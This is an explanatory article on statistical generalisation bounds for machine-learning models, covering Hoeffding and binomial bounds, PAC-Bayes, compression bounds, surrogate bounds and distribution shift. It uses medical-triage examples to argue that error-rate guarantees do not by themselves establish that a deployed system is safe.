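# Generalisation bounds and the harms of deployed AI systems

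## What a generalisation bound says and where harm enters

A generalisation bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that limits how much worse a trained model does on new data than on the data its developers built or tested it with. Developers fit a model to examples and then use it on other cases, so its performance on the examples is only indirect evidence of how it will perform later. A bound uses that performance to guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the model's average error on new cases is below a number computed from the data. The modern theory grew out of work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971 and by Valiant in 1984, though its simplest result is older and rests on a confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

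People who have to approve a system for use would like to rely on such guarantees. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) presents tight bounds as a source of "formal assurances that empirically observed performance will persist after deployment". *The research objectives and expected outcome*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), puts guarantees on model generalisation first among three topics that a research project must address. But a system whose performance persists can still be unsafe, because the harm it causes depends on which cases it gets wrong and how serious those mistakes are. The usual bound includes neither quantity.

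### Distribution, loss and risk

A triage model, for example, reads a description of a patient and classifies the case as urgent or routine. Its cases come from a distribution, which determines which cases can arise, how often each does, and what the right answer is. Nobody knows this distribution in full. Cases are independent draws if they all come from this distribution and none makes any other more or less likely, so ten records of the same patient are not ten independent draws.

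The loss is a number that scores one output of the model, here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Two averages of the loss matter, and Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, defines them in the standard way. The population risk R is the expected loss on a new case from the distribution. The empirical risk r is the average loss on the n cases in hand:

r = (loss on case 1 + loss on case 2 + … + loss on case n) / n

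An evaluator can compute r but can only bound R. The confidence, 1 − δ, describes the method rather than the particular model. If many evaluators each drew their own sample and applied a 95% bound (δ = 0.05), at least 95% of them would get a number no lower than the true R. The rest would unknowingly get a number below R because their samples happened to give an unusually low r.

### The bound from fresh test cases

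Suppose a triage model makes 100 errors on 10,000 test cases that played no part in building it, so that r is 1%. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ r + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, the square root comes to 0.0122, and the population risk is at most about 2.2%.

The proof bounds the shortfall, R − r, using any positive number λ. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the expected value of e raised to λ times the shortfall is at most e raised to λ²/8n. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. It follows that, except with probability δ, the shortfall is at most λ/8n + ln(1/δ)/λ. Choosing the λ that minimises this sum gives the formula above. Most of the slack comes from the first step, which assumes only that losses lie between 0 and 1 and so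 has to allow for the largest possible variance. That variance is 0.25, which occurs when a model is wrong half the time. At a 1% error rate, the variance is about 0.01.

When the loss is always 0 or 1, an evaluator can avoid that slack, because the number of errors in n independent cases follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound is the largest R at which 100 or fewer errors in 10,000 would still happen at least 5% of the time, which is just under 1.2%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves this exact version and describes it as essentially perfectly tight. In his example of 38 errors in 100 cases, the 90% interval shrinks modestly, from 26–50% under the square-root formula to 30–47%. The gain is much larger when the observed error rate is near zero. In the triage test, the allowance above the observed 1% falls from 1.22 percentage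 points to 0.18. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends the exact binomial result whenever the loss takes only those two values. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for losses on a finer scale and for quick arithmetic.

Both versions require the model to be fixed before the test cases can influence it. Langford describes a game in which a learner commits to a classifier before a verifier draws the examples. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) depends on the same order, because the errors on held-out cases are independent draws only if the classifier was fixed in advance. A team that tries fifty models on the same 10,000 cases and reports the best violates this condition. Bounds computed from training data must add a penalty for this kind of choice.

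They also need independence, which Langford calls the "only unverifiable assumption" in his framework. This assumption can easily fail in ordinary practice. In cross-validation, an evaluator splits the data into parts and tests on each part a model trained on the others. Gorriz points out that treating the resulting scores as independent is unjustified because the training sets overlap.

Under these conditions, the test-set bound holds for any distribution and any model, from a lookup table to a neural network with a trillion parameters. But R counts all errors equally, regardless of how much harm they cause.

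### Expected harm

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, takes a definition of risk from decision theory: the expected value of the cost of harm. Written out for a deployed model, the expected harm of one use is

H = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × F(x) × C(x)

where P(x) is how often input x arrives in deployment, F(x) is the chance that the model fails on it, and C(x) is the cost of that failure. Multiplying by the number of uses gives the total. If every failure costs 1, H is simply the failure rate, the quantity that Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines for a component of an aircraft by adding up the frequencies of the inputs it gets wrong. Error rate is thus the special case of expected harm in which all mistakes are equally bad.

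Triage differs from that case. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 cases, of which 1% are urgent, and that missing an urgent case causes 100 units of harm while an error on a routine case causes 1 unit. Every model in the table errs on exactly 1% of cases. The last two rows show the extremes of harm possible at this error rate.

| Model | Urgent cases missed (of 10,000) | Errors on routine cases (of 990,000) | Total errors | Harm in units |
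|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 19,900 |
| B | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 505,000 |
| Least harmful | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Most harmful | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Model A has the same 1% error rate in both groups. Model B misses half of all urgent cases and does about 25 times as much harm. On a test of 10,000 cases, each would make about 100 errors, and an evaluator would certify both with the same bound. Adding all the errors together hides a difference that is present in the test data, where model A would miss about one of the roughly 100 urgent cases and model B about 50.

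An error rate limits total harm only if there is a maximum harm per error. Here that maximum is 100 units, so a 1% error rate over a million cases cannot produce more than 100 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 units, the figure in the last row. This guarantee is valid but nearly useless, and a tighter bound on the error rate barely improves it. Replacing Hoeffding's 2.2% with the exact 1.2% cuts the number of errors allowed from about 22,000 to about 12,000. Either number is enough to miss every urgent case, so the worst-case harm falls only from 1,012,000 units to 1,002,000. To guarantee from the error rate alone that harm stays at or below model A's 19,900 units, an evaluator would have to show that the model makes no more than 199 errors in a million cases, a rate of about 0.02%.

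Some evidence suggests that real models can concentrate their errors in the worst cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) evaluates a consumer tool from OpenAI that advises people how soon to seek care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as the tool's first independent safety evaluation. The tool's advice was not urgent enough in 9.0% of 480 responses to cases with a single right answer, and in 51.6% of the 64 of those responses that concerned emergencies.

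That looks like model B, but the second number, the rate among emergencies, depends heavily on which emergencies an evaluator picks and how the answers are scored. It comes from four case descriptions, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, each repeated in 16 variants. The same tool recommended emergency care in all 128 responses on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and pooling the two sets lowers the rate to 17%. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the four descriptions to six other models. With the original prompts, 17% of answers were not urgent enough. When the cases were rewritten as free-text messages and the models answered in prose, the share rose to 50%. All the answers in that 50% recommended being seen the same day, but the graders had scored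 them as "within 24–48 hours".

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison on respiratory questions, reports a milder pattern. ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 gave insufficiently urgent advice in 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.3% of all cases, and in 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk cases. All three made this error more often where it could do more harm, but the increase was far smaller than model B's. Each model's rate less than doubled, and each was tested on only 50 high-risk cases.

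### From "the bound holds" to "the system is safe"

Someone who infers from a bound that a system is safe to deploy needs at least five premises:

1. The bound gives a small number for the model actually deployed.
2. The inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the data behind the bound.
3. The loss measures the harm.
4. The average is what matters.
5. The failure rate that remains is small next to the number of uses.

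The theorem can be true even if any of premises 2 to 5 is false. Its proof concerns the distribution that supplied the test cases and the loss the evaluator chose, not the hospital, the patients or how many there are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists comparable conditions for safety tests of language models: enough data to tell the hypotheses apart, test inputs that represent deployment, and good behaviour that extends beyond the specific prompts in the test. Those conditions support an inference from test results to behaviour in use, while premises 3 to 5 concern the further step from behaviour to harm.

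Mathematics can largely establish premise 1, though a valid bound isn't necessarily small. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that some bounds for modern networks are correct but numerically loose. A bound no better than guessing, which theorists call vacuous, can't support any decision. The words "actually deployed" also matter, because no theorem lets us apply one model's error count to a retrained or replacement model. The ChatGPT Health test, for example, ran from 9 to 11 January 2026 on whichever version the web interface then served.

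Premise 2 can fail without any change to the model. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) models a world that alternates between calm and crisis. It splits the gap between training and deployment into two factors: the change in how often the crisis state occurs, and the difference in the model's risk between the two states. Only the second factor depends on the model. In the triage example, if an epidemic doubles the share of urgent cases to 2%, model A's error rate stays at 1% because it errs equally in both groups. Model B's error rate rises to about 1.5%, and the harm it causes roughly doubles to just over a million units. Under EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, applicants should check this premise in service by building systems that can monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which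 performance is guaranteed.

Model B violates premise 3 from the start, since a 0-or-1 loss gives a missed heart attack the same weight as an unnecessary appointment. Varshney notes more generally that a standard loss only compares the prediction with the right answer, whereas the harm to people also depends on the case. The direction of a model's errors therefore matters as much as their number. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with physicians' decisions on 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki. The instant mode of GPT-5 identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted, but agreed on about 85% of those they did not. Qwen identified about 79% of the admitted patients, but agreed on only about 57% of the rest. If a hospital followed these models, GPT-5's errors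 would mostly send sick people home and Qwen's would mostly fill beds unnecessarily, a difference that a count of errors does not show.

If premise 3 holds, premise 4 follows for someone who cares only about total harm, because expected harm is an average and a loss that weights errors by the harm they cause will capture it. But a hospital with duties to each patient group may reject a system that keeps total harm low by concentrating failures on one group. Varshney gives another reason, unrelated to fairness, to look beyond the average. If doctors will use a model on only a handful of patients, the worst error it could make on one of them matters more than its long-run average, because over so few uses the actual harm can be far above its expected value.

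Premise 5 also fails when a system is used very many times. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that even a very small failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses. Model A, much the better of the two, misses 100 urgent cases in every million patients, so it misses 10,000 in a hundred million. Aviation engineers avoid this problem by starting from the harm and working back to an error rate. In Pai's example, an alert warns pilots who are taxiing towards a restricted area, and the safety assessment allows 4 failures in 10,000 flights due to signs the vision component misses. Because an aircraft is assumed to meet two such signs on an average flight, Pai halves the component's allowance to 2 missed signs in 10,000.

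## How bounds are proved for large models, and how tight they are

Premise 1 requires the bound to be small for the model a developer actually deploys. The test-set bound does this easily if the developer has kept enough labelled cases out of training. Much of the research on generalisation bounds is on a harder problem, computing a guarantee from the training data itself. Developers could then train on every labelled case they have, and the guarantee might also help explain why large networks work on new data.

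### Why the choice of model has a price

Training selects a model because it does well on the training data, so its error on that data tends to be lower than its error elsewhere. Luck alone can produce a large gap. If a million models answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each has a population risk of 50%, yet on 100 cases the luckiest will almost certainly get more than 70 right. Hoeffding's formula, applied to that model as if nobody had selected it, would give an upper bound of about 41% on its population risk.

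Uniform convergence avoids this mistake with a guarantee that holds for every model in a class at once. For a list of N models, the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each with a failure probability of δ/N. The chance that any of the N statements is false is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is δ. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, state the result for losses on any bounded scale. For losses between 0 and 1, every model on the list satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

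R ≤ r + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

An evaluator can now look at the data before picking a model. For the luckiest coin tosser, the penalty is 29 percentage points and the bound is about 58%, which is true but vacuous. Choosing from a short list adds little to the penalty, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of N, the number of candidate models. A team that tries fifty models on the same 10,000 cases has to add 1.9 points to the best model's error rate, compared with 1.2 for a single model chosen in advance.

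A neural network with a million parameters, each stored at 16 bits, is chosen from a far longer list of 2 to the power of 16,000,000 possible networks. With 10,000 cases, the bound's penalty for the length of that list is 23.5, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. For parameters that vary continuously, theorists replace the count with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of large networks is also enormous.

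In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that crude counting is not the only problem. They replaced the labels of standard image data sets with random ones, and ordinary networks still fitted them. A network that has memorised random labels makes no training errors but does no better than guessing on new cases. A guarantee that holds for every network the architecture can express must cover this one, so the penalty it adds to the training error must be at least the error rate of guessing. The same penalty applies to a network trained on the real labels.

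One response is to count only the models that training tends to produce. Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2019 that this can also fail. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2019 counterexample as a linear classifier, trained by a particular form of gradient descent on Gaussian data, for which no bound based on uniform convergence is tight.

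### PAC-Bayes: a penalty for departing from a prior

Uniform convergence divides the failure probability δ equally among the models, but the proof works with unequal shares too. Before seeing the data, an evaluator can give each model h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δ × P(h). The total is still at most δ, and the penalty for model h becomes

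√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

A model with a weight of one in a thousand gets the same penalty as a model chosen from 1,000 equally weighted ones, however many others the class contains. Theorists call the weights a prior. They don't have to reflect anyone's beliefs, because a badly chosen prior loosens the bound without making it false. But the evaluator must set them without using the data that go into the bound.

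The general PAC-Bayes theorem, which McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, covers a distribution Q over models as well as a single model. In the form given by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, the average population risk of models drawn from Q is at most their average empirical risk plus

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals the prior and grows as Q moves away from it. When Q picks one model with certainty, it equals ln(1/P(h)).

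Distributions are useful because any single setting of continuous weights has zero prior probability and therefore an infinite penalty. So in 2017 Dziugaite and Roy added random noise to the weights. If a network still fits the training data under a lot of noise, Q can be broad and stay fairly close to the prior. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples, though the bounds apply to networks with randomly drawn weights.

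A well-chosen prior can partly make up for scarce data. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash good at recognising hate speech, using at most 160 labelled comments per prompt. The "models" here are prompts, and the prior is the probability that a language model assigns to a prompt's wording after an introduction that mentions hate speech detection. "Is this hate speech?" is a likely prompt under this prior. At 90% confidence, the bound on its error was 46.8%, and its test error was 11.2%. A search for accuracy alone found a much less likely 30-word question. Its training error was lower (8.7% against 13.1%), but its test error was higher, at 14.1%, and its bound was 163%. Adjusted to 160 comments, that bound would still be 95%.

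The penalty therefore identified the overfitted prompt, but 46.8% is a weak guarantee. A test on 160 new comments, with the same 13.1% error rate, would have given a bound of about 17% at 90% confidence.

### Compression: a penalty for description length

For large models, the most productive prior has been based on description length. An evaluator fixes a code in advance and assigns a weight of roughly 2^−B to a model that takes B bits to write down. The penalty then depends on B, and the number of parameters matters only through its effect on B. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues used this approach to prove the first non-vacuous bounds for language model pre-training. They trained the models by adjusting only a very small set of numbers, a form of compression that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal observe makes the resulting language model substantially worse.

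Fine-tuning suits the method better, because only the change to an existing model needs a description. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study a common kind of fine-tuning in which a program checks each answer and training rewards the correct ones. A language model samples its answers, so even its accuracy on one prompt is an average. To handle this in their proof, they rewrite the sampling so that the randomness comes from outside the model. For each token, the procedure draws a random number for every entry in the vocabulary, adds it to the model's score for that entry and picks the entry with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the same probability as in ordinary sampling. The prompt and the random numbers together determine the answer,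 so Hoeffding's inequality applies to both the prompts and the random numbers.

Let a be the accuracy measured on n training prompts with k sampled answers each, and A the expected accuracy on new prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update satisfies

A ≥ a − (1 + 1/√k) × √( (B ln 2 + 2 ln B + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The term B ln 2 is the penalty for the choice of update, and 2 ln B accounts for marking where the description ends. The confidence term contains 2/δ because the proof splits δ between the prompts and the samples. The table gives the penalty in percentage points of accuracy for δ = 0.05 and many samples per prompt. A penalty of 100 points or more makes the bound vacuous regardless of the measured accuracy.

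| Length of the update | 10,000 prompts | 456,285 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 bits | 18.8 | 2.8 |
| 7,726 bits | 52 | 7.7 |
| 16 million bits | 2,355 | 349 |

A 100-bit update is about the size of 12 characters of plain text, while an update of 16 million bits can hold a million 16-bit numbers. A developer would need about 550 million prompts to bring the penalty for the larger update down to 10 percentage points.

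The second column and the third row come from the experiment on mathematics problems by Zhu and colleagues. They first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, with LoRA, a standard method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They then used this "teacher" to train a "student" whose whole update consists of 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The students' updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits in the four subjects tested: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The resulting lower bounds on accuracy were 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The formula accounts for most of the variation in the gap between the bounds and the students' measured accuracy. Mathematics had the largest gap, about 11 points, about 2 of which came from measuring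 accuracy on a subsample of 4,096 prompts. For database queries, with 2.5 million prompts, the gap was about 6 points.

These are good numbers for a 4-billion-parameter model, but they cover only the student. A company that certifies the student and deploys the teacher has no guarantee from this theorem. The students' updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers', but the students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Ordinary LoRA, applied directly to the 4-billion-parameter model, gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding. Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody has shown such compression to work without a loss of accuracy on the much larger models that companies often deploy.

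The proof also assumes that the original model, which serves as the prior, does not depend on the training prompts. Some of these prompts come from data sets that were public before Qwen3.5 was released. If its developers included them in pre-training, this assumption fails and the stated confidence does not strictly hold. Evaluators of commercial models usually cannot rule this out.

Safety classifiers may suit the method even better, because they often need only a slight adjustment to apply a new set of rules. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) proves bounds for models that judge whether another model's output is safe. In its most compact example, the adjustment to a 32-layer judge is one 2-bit number per layer, or 64 bits in all. The scale factors needed to decode these numbers took another 512 bits, but sharing one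 factor across all layers cut the total from 576 bits to 80. This method gave the tightest bounds in all 40 combinations of model, data set and loss tested. The length of the adjustment mattered more than the size of the underlying judge. However, the guarantee holds only while the source of prompts and the supervised model, including its system prompt, stay the same, so a routine update to that model means computing the bound again.

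### How little "non-vacuous" can mean

A bound can beat random guessing and still be of little use. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure a language model's loss in bits per token, where lower is better. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The penalty in their bound depends on how many features the model's activity draws on. For GPT-2 Small, the measured loss is 7.37 bits and the bound is 14.84, only slightly below the 15.62 bits from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

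The bound is therefore non-vacuous, at 0.78 bits better than guessing. Guessing means choosing among about 50,000 equally likely tokens. The bound guarantees the equivalent of choosing among about 29,000, and the measured loss corresponds to about 165. The bound also depends on how much data is used to identify the relevant features. When the researchers used 32,000 tokens instead of 200,000, it rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

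Nearly 7 of the 14.84 bits are the penalty for choosing a set of features, and most of that comes from a loose step in the counting. The selected set contains 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, so specifying the 177 left out takes much less information. Counting the possible choices of those 177 instead reduces the penalty to about 1.4 bits and the bound to about 9.3. The simplest alternative is still tighter. Because the data were held out, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the unmodified model and gives a bound of at most about 7.7 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept that the direct method is tighter and defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalises.

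Image classifiers show a similar gap. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives upper bounds of 8.8–9.4% on the error rates of convolutional networks that recognise handwritten digits. These bounds are far below the 90% error of random guessing, and their penalty term does not grow with the number of parameters. The networks' measured test error is 0.8–1.0%. Someone deciding whether to use the networks to read cheques would get a very different impression from the bounds than from the test error.

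### Certifying the original network through a surrogate

The methods so far often certify a compressed or noisy version of the network that a developer wants to use. Bazinet and colleagues connect the two with a simple observation. If the original network is wrong on an input, either a simpler surrogate is wrong as well or the two disagree. Hence

risk of the original ≤ risk of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

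An evaluator can use any method that works for the surrogate to bound its risk. Measuring how often the surrogate and the original network disagree doesn't require correct answers, so the evaluator can do it on fresh unlabelled inputs and apply the exact binomial bound. The original network can have any architecture and training procedure.

The table shows their bounds at 99% confidence for two networks, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The first two bounds apply to the original network without a surrogate.

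| Method | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Size of the weights | over 100 million % | over 10²¹ % |
| Partition of the inputs | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Surrogate with a compression bound | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |

The surrogates turn vacuous or nearly vacuous bounds into usable ones, at least for digits. For photographs, the compressed surrogate had a bound of 20.2% on its own error, and disagreement with the original added the other 15 points. The tightest bound, in the last row, comes from a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so it is a test-set bound plus disagreement. An evaluator with labels for the roughly 9,000 images in the disagreement set for photographs could have tested the original network directly and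 obtained about 6.4%.

The approach is most useful where inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive, as in a hospital with many scans and few radiologists. It also helps when a developer replaces one model with another, because the old model's error bound plus a bound on the disagreement between the two models gives a valid error bound for the new one. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of two language models to 4 bits to make them faster. In the better variants, the bound on the change in error was about 2 points.

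Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use the same kind of argument with a surrogate that needs no training. It classifies an input by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. The bound is the sum of the neighbour method's error on data held out from training, its disagreement with the network, and the disagreement between networks trained with and without the held-out data. For a network trained on the ten-class photographs, the bound came within 8.0 points of the test error. On a 100-class version, the best bound was 44.6%, the first non-vacuous one they know of for an unmodified network. They could have used the held-out labels to bound the network's error directly, usually more tightly, but they used the neighbour method because it shows where the errors come from.

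### Why no such bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues prove that better proofs can close only some of these gaps. Their theorem covers bounds computed only from the training data, the learned model and the class of models it was chosen from. It applies to overparameterised models, which they define as those from a class too rich for any algorithm to learn every task in it from the available data.

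A simple case shows why a formula based only on the training data and the trained network cannot always estimate risk accurately. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs, the network can fit any labelling of them, and the training set contains at most d/2, so at least half are unseen. Suppose also that the trained network fits every training label. If it is also right about every unseen input, its risk is 0. If the labels of unseen inputs are instead coin tosses, it gets about half of them wrong and its risk is at least about 1/4. The training data and the network are identical in both cases, so the formula gives the same number, which is off by at least about 1/8 in one of them. A valid upper bound has to allow for the second case, so it must be about 1/4 or more even if the true risk is 0.

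Gastpar and colleagues show that in their setting every such estimate fails for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and task. Knowing the training algorithm helps, but only up to a point, because an algorithm that learns one family of tasks well must have an unpredictable error rate on others that look the same from the training data. In a constructed example with 11 possible labels, estimates of the error rate are off by about 0.45 with a probability above 0.4.

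The theorem does not make any bound false, and a bound may still be tight for a particular network. Labels in real data sets are not random, and Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may not care about tightness across all distributions. They advise stating which distributions or algorithms a bound is meant for. Heavy compression is another way to avoid the problem. There are too few possible updates of 7,987 bits to fit arbitrary labels on more than about 8,000 prompts, and the training set for database queries had 2.5 million. An ordinary fine-tuned model has no such restriction. Testing on fresh labelled cases avoids the problem altogether, because a network that was only lucky on its training data will make errors on them.

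### When to use training data and when to use a fresh test

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues has a second version, without the terms that contain B, for prompts that played no part in choosing the model. With 4,096 of these fresh prompts and 64 answers to each, the penalty is 2.4 points for an update of any length. The ordinary fine-tuned teacher, for which the training data give no useful guarantee, can therefore get a tighter bound from 4,096 fresh prompts than the compressed student gets from 456,285 training prompts. For a developer who only needs a number for premise 1, a fresh test is usually the better choice.

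Lamb and colleagues object that when labelled safety examples are scarce, holding some out for testing can make the model worse. Suppose a developer trains an 80-bit adjustment on 1,000 labelled examples and gets a 10% training error. Lamb and colleagues' formula then bounds the true error rate at about 25%, with 95% confidence. If the developer trains on 700 examples instead and the model makes 30 errors on the other 300, the exact test-set bound is about 13%. Holding data out is better here unless training without those 300 examples makes the model much worse. With only a few dozen labelled examples, neither method will support a strong claim about safety.

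Bounds from training data have a clearer advantage over tests on fresh data when the aim is to understand learning, because such tests can show that a model works but give little insight into why. Göring and colleagues used the parts of their bound to design an experiment in which they broke up the grouping of classes in a network's last hidden layer. The network still fitted all its training data but no longer generalised, which suggests that the grouping helps cause generalisation.

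Developers can also use these bounds to choose between models, because a guarantee that holds for the whole class remains valid after they compare candidates on the training data. In the framework of Lamb and colleagues, recording which of 1,000 configurations the developer chose adds only 10 bits to the model's description. But the bounds can rank models wrongly. In the hate-speech experiment by Madras and colleagues, the prompt with the lowest test error, 10.4%, had a bound of 69.5%, while a prompt with an error of 11.2% had a bound of 46.8%. The two bounds used different priors, and part of the gap between them comes from the probability each prior assigned to the prompt's wording.

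## When deployment differs from the test

Premise 2 requires the inputs in deployment to come from the same distribution as the data used to compute the bound. A developer who tests a triage model on the records of one emergency department and then sells it to a chain of walk-in clinics violates this premise immediately. A hospital violates it later if it keeps using the model while its patients or equipment change. The bound still holds for the old distribution, but its implications for the new one depend on how much the evaluator knows about the change.

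### A known change in the mix of cases

The mildest kind of shift changes only how often each type of case arrives. Suppose the share of urgent cases rises from 1% to 10%, but urgent and routine cases each look the same as before. The table shows how this change affects the four triage models from the first section.

| Model | Error rate before | Error rate after | Harm per million cases before | Harm per million cases after |
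|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 19,900 | 109,000 |
| B | 1% | 5.5% | 505,000 | 5,005,000 |
| Least harmful | 1% | 0.9% | 10,000 | 9,100 |
| Most harmful | 1% | 10% | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

As in the smaller epidemic in the first section, model B's error rate rises and model A's stays the same. But model A now causes more than five times as much harm as before, and someone who tracked only its error rate would miss the increase.

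An evaluator who doesn't know where a model's errors lie can still limit how high its error rate could be in deployment. For each input, she divides its frequency in deployment by its frequency in the test data. This likelihood ratio is 10 for urgent cases and about 0.91 for routine ones. No input has become more than ten times as common, so the error rate can't have grown more than tenfold, and a population risk of 1% in the old setting implies at most 10% in the new one. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, state the same condition as a lower limit on the ratio of old to new frequencies. The factor of ten can't be improved without more information, since the most harmful model in the table goes from 1% to 10%. A test gives only an upper bound on the old risk, so the exact bound of 1.2% from 10,000 test cases becomes 12% in the new setting.

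Most models are far from this worst case, and the test data contain evidence of how far. Reweighting uses that evidence. The evaluator multiplies the loss on each test case by its likelihood ratio before averaging. In a test of 10,000 cases, model B misses about 50 of the 100 urgent cases and gets about 50 of the 9,900 routine ones wrong, which gives

(50 × 10 + 50 × 0.91) / 10,000 = 5.5%

This is the correct error rate for the new setting. To calculate it, the evaluator needed only the new share of urgent cases, not any cases from the setting itself. Developers can use the same weights in training so that the model fits the cases it will be used on.

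The weighted estimate is right on average but noisier than the one it replaces. A weighted loss ranges from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's allowance for 10,000 cases grows from 1.2 percentage points to 12. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a version of the inequality for weighted data and note that estimates converge fastest when all cases have equal weight. By their formula, an evaluator who pools 10,000 old cases with 100 new ones and gives each group half the total weight gets the precision of only about 400 equally weighted cases.

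For weights of 10, a sharper inequality would remove much of the slack, because model B's weighted estimate has a standard error of only about 0.7 points. With much larger weights, the estimate itself becomes unreliable. Suppose one kind of case makes up 1 in 10,000 of the test distribution and 1 in 10 of deployment, so that its weight is 1,000. A test of 10,000 cases contains one such case on average. If it contains exactly one, the model's answer to that case moves the estimated error rate by 10 percentage points. With probability 37% it contains none, and the estimate then has no information about a tenth of deployment.

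The ratio is infinite for inputs that occur in deployment but never in the test data. Suppose that a tenth of a clinic's patients are children and that the test data included only adults. If the adults are the same as before, the total error rate is at most 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. The 10% comes from assuming that the model is wrong about every child, and reweighting the adults can't reduce it. The evaluator could assume that children with a given set of symptoms need the same care as adults, but the guarantee would depend on a claim about medicine that the test data can't support.

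### A bound that uses unlabelled inputs

A developer rarely knows the likelihood ratios. More often she has labelled data from the old setting, which theorists call the source, and a collection of unlabelled inputs from the new one, the target. Ben-David and colleagues proved the standard bound for this situation. Apart from an allowance for finite samples, every model in a given class satisfies

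target error ≤ source error + divergence + error of the best joint model

The source error is the model's error rate in the old setting. The divergence term compares how often two models disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs, and it equals the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of models in the class. (The paper defines its divergence as twice this number and halves it in the bound.) The best joint model is the single model with the lowest sum of source and target errors, and this sum is the third term.

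Suppose the triage model errs on 5% of source cases, the rate at which any two models disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between source and target, and the best joint model errs on 1% of cases in each setting. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17, so the triage model errs on at most 17% of target cases.

The proof uses the best joint model as a surrogate, in the sense of the previous section, so the triage model's error on target cases is at most the joint model's 1% plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. On source cases, they disagree only when one of them is wrong, which happens at most 5% + 1% = 6% of the time. On target cases, they disagree at most 10 percentage points more often, so at most 16% of the time. The triage model's target error is therefore at most 1% + 16% = 17%.

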